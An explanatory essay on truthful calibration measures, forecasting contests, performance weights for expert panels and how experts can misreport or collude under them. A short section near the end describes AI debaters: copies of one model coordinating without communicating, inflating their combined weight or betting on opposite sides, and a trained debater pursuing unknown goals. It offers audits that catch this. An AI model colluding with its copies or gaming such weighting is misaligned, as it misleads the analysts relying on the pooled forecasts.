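Misreporting can lower a forecaster's measured calibration error even when all the answers arrive together. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are all different and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster uses each number once, so the ECE compares each probability with a single yes or no. With ten questions, her expected ECE is 0.48. If she says 50% every time, it is 0.12. Rounding to a few bins does not fully solve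 the problem. Hartline and colleagues show that under all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error and often reduces it.

### Measures that make honesty nearly optimal

In Haghtalab and colleagues' definition of approximate truthfulness, a measure is (α, β)-truthful if an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most α times the lowest that any strategy could achieve, plus β. Exact truthfulness means α = 1 and β = 0. A measure that always gave zero would be exactly truthful, so they also require a measure to be complete (the average penalty for correct forecasts tends to zero) and sound (the average penalty for systematically wrong forecasts does not). The Brier score is exactly truthful but not complete, since correct forecasts of 50% always receive a penalty of 0.25.

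Their own measure starts from the smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts such as 49% and 50% almost as one group. This error is the largest value of Σ f(r)(y − r), where r is the forecast, y is 1 or 0, and the weight f(r) lies between −1 and 1 and changes gradually with r. They compute it on a random subset of the questions, keeping each with probability one half, and average over all possible subsets. In the example with blocks of three, the strategic forecaster no longer knows whether a coin toss and the answer she used to offset it will both count. Honesty is then optimal up to a constant factor, even if the outcomes depend on one another. But the theorem does not give the constant, so a designer cannot tell how much an honest forecaster might lose.

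Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a forecaster with no knowledge can keep the average penalty under their approximately truthful measure close to zero on any long sequence, and they consider this an advantage. A judge who wants to know whether a debater has any knowledge therefore needs a different test.

In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) also require that a low error limit the losses of anyone who acts on the forecasts, compared with acting on the overall frequency. They prove that no complete measure with this guarantee can be even approximately truthful in every case. Their measure, subsampled step calibration, takes a random subset as before, totals the bias of the forecasts below each possible cutoff, and uses the largest total. It is truthful up to a constant factor when outcomes are independent. When they are not, a similar truthfulness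 guarantee requires a little random noise in the true probabilities.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful when answers arrive one at a time, even if the outcomes are independent. Suppose the first five events are fair coin tosses and the next five are certain to happen. There is a 1 in 32 chance that none of the first five happens. An honest forecaster would then have given 50% to five events that all failed to happen, so her forecasts would look miscalibrated. If she also says 50% for the five certain events, exactly half of the ten events she gave 50% will happen, and her forecasts will look calibrated. By lying only in this case, she gets a better average score than if she were always honest.

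This example assumes that the measure doesn't depend on the order of the questions. The general proof starts with a well-calibrated record and changes it, one question at a time, into a badly calibrated one. The expected error must rise at some step, and Gokul and colleagues construct a situation in which a forecaster gains by lying at that step.

The gain from misreporting can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues also build measures for which the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected penalty to the lowest possible expected penalty approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. They take the average smooth calibration error, ignore anything below a threshold, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. An honest forecaster's error rarely exceeds the threshold by chance, so honest forecasters have little reason to misreport later forecasts to improve their records.

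### An exactly truthful measure when answers arrive together

Hartline and colleagues found an exactly truthful measure for when all forecasts are made before any answer is revealed. Their averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) splits the forecasts into two bins, those below a boundary and those at or above it. It sums the differences between forecasts and outcomes in each bin, squares each sum, adds the two squares, and divides by N². It then averages the result over all boundaries between 0 and 1.

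If the true probabilities are p₁, …, p_N, the expected ATB equals the ATB that the forecasts would have against those probabilities, plus

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N².

Honest reporting makes the first part zero. The second part comes from chance, and misreporting cannot change it, because the variances of independent events add up to the same total however the forecaster splits the events between bins. The ECE lacks this property because the forecaster can average out chance errors by putting more forecasts in one bin.

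Suppose a forecaster believes that two independent events have chances of 20% and 80%:

| She says | Expected ATB |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% (honest) | 0.08 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.08 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.10 |

She does no better or worse by saying 50% twice than by being honest. Honesty becomes the only best strategy if she has to choose her method before she knows which questions she will get. With ten questions drawn at random from these two kinds, honesty has an expected ATB of 0.016, compared with 0.025 for always saying 50%.

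*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to events with more than two outcomes. Under its measures, if two forecasters are both calibrated, the more informative one never has a larger expected error.

Dependence breaks the guarantee. If two events each have a 50% chance but always happen together, honest forecasts have an expected ATB of 0.25. Saying 21% for one and 79% for the other lowers it to 0.20, since the two errors then often fall in different bins. The results differ in whether they need independent outcomes:

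| Result | When answers arrive | Needs independent outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra: an ignorant forecaster can pass | One at a time | No |
| Al-Najjar and Weinstein: a judge can identify the informed forecaster | One at a time | No |
| Haghtalab and colleagues: honesty is optimal up to a constant factor | One at a time | No |
| Qiao and Zhao: the same for subsampled step calibration | One at a time | Yes, or noise in the true probabilities |
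| Gokul and colleagues: exact truthfulness is impossible | One at a time | No; it is impossible even with independence |
| Gokul and colleagues: honesty is almost optimal | One at a time | No |
| Hartline and colleagues: ATB is exactly truthful | All together | Yes |

### Ten or twenty quantile questions

None of these measures suits the classical model's questions as they stand, because the proofs assume that the expert states probabilities for events the analyst has chosen. An expert who states quantiles sets the boundaries of those events herself. If the analyst treats each median as a 50% forecast, honest medians on ten questions have an expected ATB of 0.025. The count matcher, who knows that five true values will fall below her medians and five above, gets exactly zero.

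The analyst could instead fix a threshold for each quantity and ask for a probability, such as the chance that more than 5% of children went unvaccinated. ATB would then be truthful if the quantities were independent and the true values were revealed only after all the forecasts. Using several thresholds for the same quantity would give dependent events, so ten quantities provide only ten usable events.

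Ten events are too few to measure calibration well. Hartline and colleagues prove that, with N events, no measure can reliably detect a calibration error smaller than a constant multiple of 1/√N, which is 0.32 for ten events and 0.22 for twenty. Suppose two experts each say 50% for ten independent events, but the first expert's events really have a 50% chance and the second's have a 70% chance. An analyst who flags an ATB of 0.04 or more would catch the second expert 66% of the time and wrongly flag the first 34% of the time.

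The measures for answers that arrive one at a time require even longer records. In one version of Gokul and colleagues' construction, the threshold is N^(−1/4), or 0.47 for twenty questions. An expert who said 50% for twenty events, eighteen of which happened, would have a smooth calibration error of 0.40. This is below the threshold, so the expert would receive only the Brier part of the penalty. In the same version, the proven bound on the honest forecaster's disadvantage doesn't fall to 5% until about 37,000 questions. The true disadvantage may be much smaller, but the bound is too loose to be useful for the number of questions a human panel answers. An AI debater could answer 37,000 questions, though the analyst would need known answers to all of them.

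## Turning scores into weights when experts compete or collude

The analyst divides each expert's weight by the panel's total, so an expert who wants influence cares about her share. A score that rewards honesty before this division can stop rewarding it afterwards. Cooke's propositions concern the weight before the division, so they do not settle whether honesty maximises an expert's share. Figures below without a cited source follow from the definitions.

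### Shares reward caution

Suppose an expert's only rival has a weight of 0.1. If the expert is certain of a weight of 0.44, she gets 0.44/0.54, or 81%, of the total weight. If she instead has equal chances of a weight of 0.88 or 0, her expected weight is still 0.44, but her share is 90% half the time and zero otherwise, which averages 45%. Her average share falls because doubling her weight raises her share by only 9 percentage points, while a weight of 0 lowers it by 81.

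This also distorts strictly proper scores. Suppose an expert faces the same rival, and her weight is 1 minus her Brier score on a single question. If she thinks an event has an 80% chance, she maximises her expected share by saying about 65%, which protects her in case the event doesn't happen. Over ten such questions, luck matters less, and her best answer is about 78%.

The rival's weight usually depends on the outcome too, and this can push her the other way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and her only rival says 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival's weight is zero and any positive weight gives her the whole share, so she only needs to prepare for the case where it does happen. Her expected share is 71% if she says 50%, 74% if she says 80%, and almost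 75% if she says 99%.

Giving all the weight to the top scorer rewards experts for gambling when they expect to be behind. If the rival has a weight of 0.6, an expert with a guaranteed 0.44 always loses, while one who takes a 50% chance of 0.88, and otherwise gets 0, wins half the time.

### The cut-off that depends on everyone

The classical model's optimised cut-off, which the analyst picks to give the pool the best score, works somewhat like a contest. The best-calibrated expert keeps some weight at every cut-off the analyst tries, but any other expert can lose all her weight because of her colleagues' answers.

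Suppose Ann has the highest calibration score, Bea the second highest and Cleo the lowest, and their weights without a cut-off would be 50%, 40% and 10%. Ann alone scores 0.60, Ann and Bea together score 0.55, and all three score 0.50. The analyst picks the option with the highest score, which is Ann alone, so Bea gets zero weight. If Cleo then changes her answers so that the pool of three scores 0.65, the analyst keeps all three and Bea's weight rises to 40%, although Bea has not changed her answers.

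Cooke says that leaving out experts with good scores doesn't mean rejecting them, because a smaller group already captures what they know. That is a reasonable defence of the pool, but an expert who wants influence now has a reason to aim for the top calibration score or to write answers that complement those of a stronger colleague. Cooke's proof also takes the threshold as given, but here the analyst chooses it after seeing the answers and the true values. Fixing the threshold in advance, for instance at 0.05, removes this problem, though not the distortion from dividing by the total.

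### Contests with one winner

Forecasting tournaments usually give the prize to whoever has the best total score. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes three people forecasting an event with a 50% chance. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is exactly right but cannot win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. She would win half the time if she said 0% or 100%.

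Real contestants do this. The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a data science competition platform, told an interviewer that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty the only best strategy unless it picks the winner partly at random. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many forecasts, but with a fixed number of yes-or-no questions, there are only finitely many sets of outcomes on which she could win. Two different forecasts must therefore win on exactly the same outcomes, and if one of them is her honest forecast, she has no reason to prefer it to the other.

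Their first mechanism, ELF, is therefore a lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning on a question is

(1/n) × (1 + the others' average Brier score − her own Brier score)

and the mechanism averages these chances over all the questions. Her own score enters with a fixed multiplier, and she cannot affect the rest, so she does best by being honest. This is true for any number of questions, even if they share a cause and even if she thinks the other forecasters know more than she does.

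An analyst could skip the lottery and use each expert's chance of winning as their weight. Two debaters with average Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.20 would get 55% and 45%. Honesty would exactly maximise each debater's expected weight, but the weights would respond only weakly to accuracy. No one in a panel of n can get more than 2/n, so a perfect forecaster in a panel of ten gets at most 20%. Under mild conditions, Witkowski and colleagues show that with two forecasters and one question, any mechanism that ever favours the more accurate forecaster more strongly than ELF does must either reward misreporting or sometimes favour the less accurate one.

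Their second mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, its chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 1. It requires the stronger assumption that nothing about one question, including the other forecasters' answers to it, would change a forecaster's beliefs about any other question. It also takes many questions to pick the better forecaster reliably. If two debaters' expected Brier scores differ by 0.1, the better one has a 55% chance of winning each lottery. Her chance of winning the prize is 62% with ten questions and 67% with twenty, and it takes about 270 questions to reach 95%.

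### How many questions the guarantees need

Frongillo and colleagues look for a faster rule by giving up exact honesty. They use multiplicative weights, a standard method in machine learning, in which a forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to

exp(η × the sum over questions of 1 minus her Brier score)

where η is a small number the organiser chooses. When η is small, one question changes the chances almost in proportion to her score on it, so she has almost the same incentives as under the score itself. They prove that with independent questions and η below 1/4, any forecast more than 4η from her belief is worse than some other forecast, whatever the others do. With η = 0.01, a sensible forecaster stays within four percentage points of her belief.

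This also limits how much the weights can differ. Suppose one debater's average Brier score is better by 0.1. With η = 0.01, the two debaters get 50.5% and 49.5% of the weight after twenty questions. After 1,000 questions, the better one gets 73%. Raising η separates the debaters sooner but weakens the guarantee, which becomes vacuous once 4η reaches 1.

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to questions that share causes. Its condition, block correlation, lets each question depend strongly on a block of at most b questions, including itself. Learning the answers to all questions outside the block must change the question's probability only slightly. The paper's example is elections for local representatives, where results within a state are strongly correlated and national trends have a smaller effect on all races.

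A limit like this is necessary because a hidden common cause can make even a long record misleading. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether every event has a 25% chance or every event has a 75% chance. A forecaster who cannot see the toss should say 50% throughout. But if one rival always says 25% and another always says 75%, one of them will almost always look better than she does.

The table shows how many questions the proofs require for a 95% chance of picking a forecaster whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. This is a loose target, because the two rain forecasters in Nane and Cooke's example had Brier scores 0.08 apart.

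| Rule | Assumption about the questions | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total score, if everyone is honest | Independent | 738 | 1,060 | 1,520 |
| I-ELF | Independent | 877 | 29,600 | 444,000 |
| Multiplicative weights, blocks of 1 | Weak dependence allowed | 231,000 | 295,000 | 387,000 |
| Multiplicative weights, blocks of 5 | Strong dependence within blocks | 5.8 million | 7.4 million | 9.7 million |

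The proofs guarantee that these numbers of questions are enough, but fewer may do, as the 270 questions for two debaters under I-ELF show. The number of questions needed for multiplicative weights grows only with the logarithm of the panel's size, which helps in contests with hundreds of entrants but does little for a panel of ten people or for two debaters. For these small groups, the square of the block size matters more, because seed questions often share causes.

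Both papers on multiplicative weights assume that a forecaster's beliefs would not change if she saw the others' answers. Witkowski and colleagues show why this matters with a mechanism that scales each forecaster's score by what others report. The mechanism rewards honesty if she thinks the others know nothing useful. But in their example, the others' reports tend to be high when the event will happen, so her score counts for more then, and a forecaster who believes 80% does best to report about 84%. ELF avoids this because it only adds or subtracts the others' answers and never multiplies her score by them.

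### When the best forecaster hedges

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that picking the forecaster with the best total score can reward misreporting even when there are many questions, contrary to what many organisers assume. A forecaster who is far ahead can protect her lead by moving her answers towards her rivals', which makes her score worse on average but less variable.

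Suppose an expert and one rival compete for a prize that goes to whoever has the better Brier score. On each of ten independent questions, she knows which answer has a 90% chance of being right, while her rival knows nothing and always says 50%. If she reports 90%, she loses when more than three of her answers are wrong and ties when exactly three are. If she reports 70%, she loses when more than four are wrong and ties at four. If a coin flip settles ties, reporting 70% instead of 90% cuts her chance of losing from 4.1% to 0.7%. It also worsens her expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13, but she cares only about the prize.

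Monroe and colleagues prove that in this kind of setting there is no equilibrium in which everyone stays close to honest, however many questions the organiser adds. But the gain from misreporting shrinks quickly with more questions. With twenty, saying 70% reduces her chance of losing by less than one percentage point, which many people would not bother to pursue. An organiser who expects honest answers is then counting on forecasters to ignore small gains.

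They also find conditions under which two contestants stay nearly honest. Each must put her chance of winning roughly between 20% and 80% and be unsure what her rival will say. The theorem also requires the difference between their total scores to have a standard deviation above 4, which ten independent questions can never produce, because each changes the difference by at most 1. With more questions, the bound on misreporting shrinks roughly with the fourth root of their number, as long as the contest stays close. But if one contestant is steadily better, a long record makes her lead obvious and brings back the reason to hedge.

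Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the top scorer still tends to be the best forecaster even when forecasters hedge. That may be good enough for a contest that only awards a prize, but an analyst who pools the winner's probabilities would be using a hedged 70% where the forecaster believed 90%.

### Weights that work like bets

One way to keep shares honest is to treat them as money. In a wagering mechanism, each expert stakes some amount on her forecast, and the mechanism redistributes the stakes according to everyone's scores. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, build on a mechanism by Lambert and colleagues. If the stakes add up to 1, each expert gets back

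stake × (1 − her own score + the stake-weighted average score)

where the score is a proper penalty between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score. The payments always add up to the total staked. An expert's payment falls in a straight line as her own penalty rises, so the forecast that minimises her expected penalty also maximises her expected payment.

Freeman and colleagues use an expert's current weight as her stake. An inaccurate expert could lose too much in one round and take very long to recover, so they let her stake only a fraction η of her weight. The new weight is

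new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (her own score − the weighted average score)]

Suppose Ann has a weight of 60%, Bea has 40%, and η is 0.2. Ann believes an event has a 70% chance, and Bea says 40%. If Ann says 70% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.36, and the weighted average is 0.198. Ann's new weight is 0.6 × [1 − 0.2 × (0.09 − 0.198)], or 61.3%, and Bea's is 38.7%. If Ann gives other answers, her weight changes as follows:

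| Ann says | Her weight if the event happens | Her weight if it doesn't | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60.96% | 59.04% | 60.38% |
| 70% (honest) | 61.30% | 58.42% | 60.43% |
| 80% | 61.54% | 57.70% | 60.38% |

The weights add up to 1 after every question without any division. Ordinary multiplicative weights do need a division, and Freeman and colleagues show that this can reward misreporting. Suppose Ann believes 50% and at least two other experts say 0%. She gains by saying more than 50%, because if the event happens, the others lose weight and her remaining weight becomes a larger share of the total. With two such experts, equal starting weights and η = 0.2, her best answer is about 52%, a small distortion.

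Whether the division matters depends on what experts want. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, assume that each expert cares about her weight before any division. Under that assumption, ordinary multiplicative weights reward honesty if the penalty is the squared error. Freeman and colleagues object that doubling everyone's weight should not make anyone better off, since no one's influence changes. Their objection also applies to the classical model, because the linear pool depends only on each expert's share of the total weight.

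The choice of penalty matters under either assumption, because penalising experts by the plain distance between forecast and outcome still rewards rounding to 0% or 100%. In an example from Roughgarden and Schrijvers, one expert believes the probability of yes is 49% and another is certain of yes. The first reports 0%, so the panel appears tied even though its beliefs clearly favour yes. This is a practical concern because the polling site FiveThirtyEight, which weighted pollsters partly by past performance, ranked them mainly by this kind of error.

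Freeman and colleagues prove that after T questions, the total penalty of forecasts drawn from K experts by their rule exceeds the best expert's by at most 2√(T ln K). For two experts, this bound is 0.37 per question after 20 questions, which is too loose to be useful because always forecasting 50% gives a penalty of only 0.25 per question. After 1,000 questions, the bound falls to 0.05. The weights also shift slowly. With equal starting weights, the value of η that the bound recommends for 20 questions, and a steady difference of 0.1 in Brier score, the better expert has about 59% of the weight after those 20 questions.

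The guarantee applies to experts who consider only their weight on the next question. A debater who expects to answer many questions might accept a loss now for more influence later. Frongillo and colleagues show that multiplicative weights still work well when experts look further ahead, as long as no expert uses a strategy that is worse than another whatever the other experts do. The total penalty then exceeds what the best expert's true beliefs would have incurred by an amount that grows only as the square root of the number of questions. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) studies rules under which such experts report exactly what they believe.

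Other work adapts the approach to different ways of consulting experts. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) covers a judge who picks several experts at once. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) covers a judge who hears from one expert at a time, and recommends changing weights in proportion to the penalty to keep experts honest. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that, within one class of rules, the ones that keep experts honest are exactly those that work like a wagering mechanism, with payments that are never negative and always add up to the total staked.

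### Experts who coordinate

All these guarantees assume that each expert acts alone. Two experts who share their rewards can misreport and be sure of a better combined score, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose Ann believes 60% and Bea believes 80%. If they answer honestly, their Brier scores add up to 0.20 if the event happens and 1.00 if it doesn't. If both say 70%, the totals are 0.18 and 0.98, which is 0.02 lower, and therefore better, in either case.

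The saving always equals the sum of the squared distances between their honest answers and the average, so experts who disagree more can gain more. The logarithmic score has the same weakness. If both experts say about 71%, their total logarithmic penalty falls by 0.049 whether or not the event happens. The analyst also loses information, because she no longer sees that her experts disagree.

Two debaters who make up the whole panel cannot raise their combined share this way, since it is already 100%. In a larger panel, colluders gain at the expense of everyone else. If Ann and Bea sit on a panel of three under ELF, saying 70% raises their combined chance on that question by a third of a percentage point. The gain is small but certain, and they can repeat it.

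A rule is arbitrage-free if no group can coordinate its answers to lower its total penalty whatever happens. For three experts, let e be the probability an expert gave to the outcome that did not occur, and let E be the sum of her two colleagues' values of e. The following penalty is arbitrage-free:

e² + 3E − E²

The first term is her Brier score. She cannot influence the other two terms, so an expert acting alone still does best by reporting honestly. If Ann and Bea coordinate, their total penalty depends only on the sum of their answers, so they gain nothing if both answer 70% instead of 60% and 80%. If they change the sum, they do worse under one of the two outcomes.

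This protection rules out sure gains, but a group willing to take risks can still raise its expected reward. If everyone comes to believe the event is 70% likely, Ann and Bea maximise their combined expected reward by both saying 100%. The penalty is also unsuitable for setting weights. Suppose the three experts say 90%, 80% and 70%, and the event happens. Their penalties are 1.26, 1.08 and 0.90, so the most accurate expert gets the largest penalty. A sponsor could use the rule to pay experts, but weights based on these penalties would often favour the wrong expert.

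The classical model allows a different kind of collusion, in which an accomplice gives up her own score to help another expert. Cooke notes that widening the background range makes everyone look more informative and reduces the relative differences between experts. Suppose a vague expert states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on every question, and a precise one states 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. On a range from 0 to 1, the precise expert's information score is almost eight times the vague expert's. If an accomplice's absurd answers widen every range tenfold, the precise expert's score is less than twice the vague expert's. The accomplice gets little or no weight but greatly improves the vague expert's position relative to the precise one. The analyst can prevent this by fixing the ranges before anyone answers.

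### Copies of one model

To collude, human experts need a way to agree on a plan and a reason to trust each other. Copies of one AI model may need neither, because each can work out what the others will do from the instructions they share. Whoever runs the copies can also add more at little cost.

The main advantage of entering identical copies of a model is that the pool counts them more than once. Averaging their answers gains nothing, since the answers are the same. If a model and its rival have equal weights, each has half the influence. If the model's owner enters three copies, and each earns the same weight as the rival, the copies together have 75% of the influence. A proper score doesn't prevent this, because every copy may be reporting honestly.

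Copies can also take opposite sides of a bet. If Bob and Charlie were copies of one model in the contest with Alice, their owner would win whatever happened, even though both forecasts were bad. The optimised cut-off has a similar weakness, because an owner can enter many copies with different answers and let the analyst's search pick out the luckiest.

The usual check for dependence on one expert is to remove her and recompute the pool. Cooke recommends studying how robust the optimised pool is to losing experts. An auditor should repeat the whole calculation each time, including the background ranges, the cut-off and the weights. A large change in the answers to the target questions shows that the study depends heavily on the removed expert. If removing an expert with no weight changes the weights of the others, she influences the result in a way that the published weights do not show.

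Removing experts one at a time can miss copies, because the remaining copies still pull the pooled forecast toward their shared answer. Suppose three copies say 90%, an independent expert says 50%, and all four have equal weights. The pooled forecast is 80%. Removing one copy lowers it only to 77%, but removing all three lowers it to 50%. The auditor should therefore remove whole groups that share a model, a developer or an employer.

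An analyst can test a weighting rule by entering one expert twice. If the pool moves towards her, the rule rewards copying, as the classical model's usually does. The analyst can correct this by making all copies of a model share one weight, which counts the three copies above once and gives a pool of 70%. This requires knowing which entrants are copies. Similar answers are weak evidence of copying, because independent experts who have read the same studies will also agree. A designer who uses AI debaters should therefore record which model produced each answer.

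## Keeping experts honest on questions that are never scored

A scoring rule can reward or penalise an expert only for answers that someone checks. In the classical model, those are her answers to the seed questions. She can therefore earn weight on the seed questions and then give whatever answer suits her on a target question. Even a strictly proper rule can't prevent this, because her answer to the target question doesn't affect her score. Figures below without a cited source follow from the definitions.

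### Earning weight and spending it

The same problem arises with any adviser whose motives are unclear. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser and can judge him only by his actions. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, he then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

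A seed record is a reputation of this kind. Suppose a city council asks two experts, Ann and Bea, for the probability that lowering its speed limit would prevent at least five deaths a year. The council will lower the limit if their pooled probability is above 50%. Nobody will ever know the true answer, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under the other limit. Ann believes the probability is 40%, and Bea says 30%. If both are honest, the council keeps the old limit whatever their weights are. But if the limit is lowered, Ann's firm will get a €20,000 contract to replace the road signs.

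Ann first answers the seed questions, which determine her weight, and then states a probability for the target question. To find her best plan, start from the end. Nobody will score her answer to the target question, so she says whatever gets the limit lowered:

| Ann's weight | What she has to say to tip the decision |
|---|---|
| 20% | Not possible, even at 100% |
| 30% | Just over 97% |
| 50% | Just over 70% |
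| 70% | Just over 59% |
| 90% | Just over 52% |

More weight helps an expert who plans to answer the unscored questions dishonestly, so she also wants to do well on the seed questions. If the scoring rule rewards honesty, she answers the seed questions honestly. An honest expert with the same knowledge would give the same answers, so no analysis of the seed record can tell the two experts apart.

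The table also shows a drawback of weights that work well. They give most of the influence to whoever knows most, and that person then needs only a small lie to change the decision. With 70% of the weight, Ann can change it by saying 60% when she believes 40%, and an answer of 60% would not surprise a reader.

Item weights make things worse, because Ann can also raise her weight on the target question by narrowing her ranges there. Suppose she and Bea have equal calibration scores and both have an information score of 1 on that question. If Ann narrows her ranges to a tenth of their width and the background range stays the same, her share of the weight rises from 50% to 75%.

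Repeated dealings don't necessarily keep an adviser honest. An adviser who hopes for more work has a reason to avoid lies that might be discovered, but no one will ever discover a lie about the speed limit.

### Compensating an expert for her stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) addresses experts who have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In its example, a mayor chooses between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall based on the chance of rain, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

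Suppose the mayor pays the forecaster €100 × (1 − her Brier score) and rents the hall if her forecast chance of rain is above 40%. The hall's owner pays her €50 if the mayor rents it. She believes the chance of rain is 30%.

| She says | Expected pay for accuracy | Gain from the hall | Total | Total if the mayor deducts €50 for the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €79.00 | €0 | €79.00 | €79.00 |
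| 41% | €77.79 | €50 | €127.79 | €77.79 |

Without the deduction, the lie costs her €1.21 and earns her €50. If the mayor subtracts €50 whenever she rents the hall, honesty pays best again. Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty optimal if, and only if, it has the form

payment = a proper score − the expert's own benefit from the decision taken.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, because the mayor can promise to deduct the benefit of whatever decision she takes. Keeping the threshold secret without making a deduction is weaker protection, because a forecaster who can roughly guess the threshold may still gain by exaggerating.

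She also has to be willing to take part. Suppose the hall is worth €90 to her. If she believes the chance of rain is 50%, she expects €75 for accuracy and loses €90, so she expects to end up €15 worse off by giving a forecast. If she believes it is 30%, she expects €79, but she could get €90 by staying silent if the mayor would then rent the hall anyway. A flat fee of €15 on top of the accuracy pay would cover the shortfall in both cases.

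The mayor must know what each decision is worth to the forecaster. Suppose the mayor deducts €50 but the hall is worth €55 to the forecaster. The forecaster still gains €5 by changing the decision, so she will misreport whenever her honest forecast is less than about 22 percentage points below the threshold. Multiplying the accuracy pay by ten reduces this to about 7 points. Boutilier's general bounds follow the same pattern, and he notes that misreports near a threshold harm the decision maker less, because she is almost indifferent there. He also recommends choosing experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests match the decision maker's, which avoids most of the expense.

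The council can apply only half of this remedy to a question that never resolves. It could cancel Ann's stake by barring her firm from the contract, without knowing how many deaths the change prevented, but it has no accuracy score to add. Boutilier's theorem implies that Ann then gets the same payoff whatever she says, so she has no reason to lie, but also none to tell the truth or think hard about the question. If her benefit depended on the outcome as well as the decision, the council couldn't work out the exact deduction needed to cancel her stake either.

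The deduction must also take away something the expert values as much as her stake. Having less weight in a later study will hardly offset a €20,000 contract. Stakes such as political conviction or loyalty to a former employer are even harder to measure. A developer who trains an AI debater to win also creates a stake, but may know the training reward without knowing what the trained system will pursue.

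### Whether skill carries over between questions

Even if everyone is honest, performance weights also fail if experts who do well on seed questions do no better than their peers on other questions. Analysts can seldom check this on target questions, so they usually set the weights with some of the seed questions and test the resulting pool on the rest. In the tests below, a "win" means the performance-weighted pool had a higher product of calibration and information than the equal-weight pool.

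Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and used the pool to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weights predicted better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better in at least 9 studies 21% of the time.

Cooke checked half of these results and confirmed the numbers, but objected to the method. Removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly, which tilts the pool towards a bad answer on that question. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, the other gives it 20%, and the analyst weights each expert by the probability they gave the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights and the pool gives heads a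 50% chance. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert has four times the second's weight, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Each of the other tosses also gets 32% when it is removed, so the pool's likelihood over all ten is about a hundredth of what it would be at 50%.

The example exaggerates the problem because it uses a perfectly balanced record. If the record is six heads and four tails, removing a head leaves a pool that gives heads a 68% chance, which is a good prediction of the removed toss. The prediction error per toss, averaged over all the records a fair coin could produce, is the same as when predicting a new toss from nine earlier ones. This applies to scores that add up toss by toss, but Clemen's comparison combined predictions from ten different pools into one calibration score, so some bias may remain.

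The weights can change a great deal when the analyst removes one question. In a study that used 23 seed questions about how radioactive material disperses in the air, Cooke found that one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which question was missing.

Cooke preferred to split the seed questions in half, set the weights on one half and test the pool on the other, then swap. Thirteen studies had enough questions for this, and he reports that performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He puts the probability of doing that well by luck at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins, and for 20 or more it is 0.0047. The two comparisons within a study also use the same experts, so they aren't independent. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and split them in two. Luck alone would produce at least nine wins in the eleven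 studies with a clear result about 3% of the time, which is encouraging but rests on few studies.

The later tests are larger. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covered 33 studies from after 2006. It set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 studies, which would happen by luck about once in 1,500 times. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the count to 42 wins in 49 studies.

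Other researchers' results were mixed. According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 older studies and later found none in 40, using Clemen's method. Lin and Cheng's published scores differed greatly from those of the original studies, which makes both results hard to interpret. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights performed better in 45.

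The performance-weighted pools won because their distributions were narrower, even though they were less well calibrated on the test questions than the equal-weight pools. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on test questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights.

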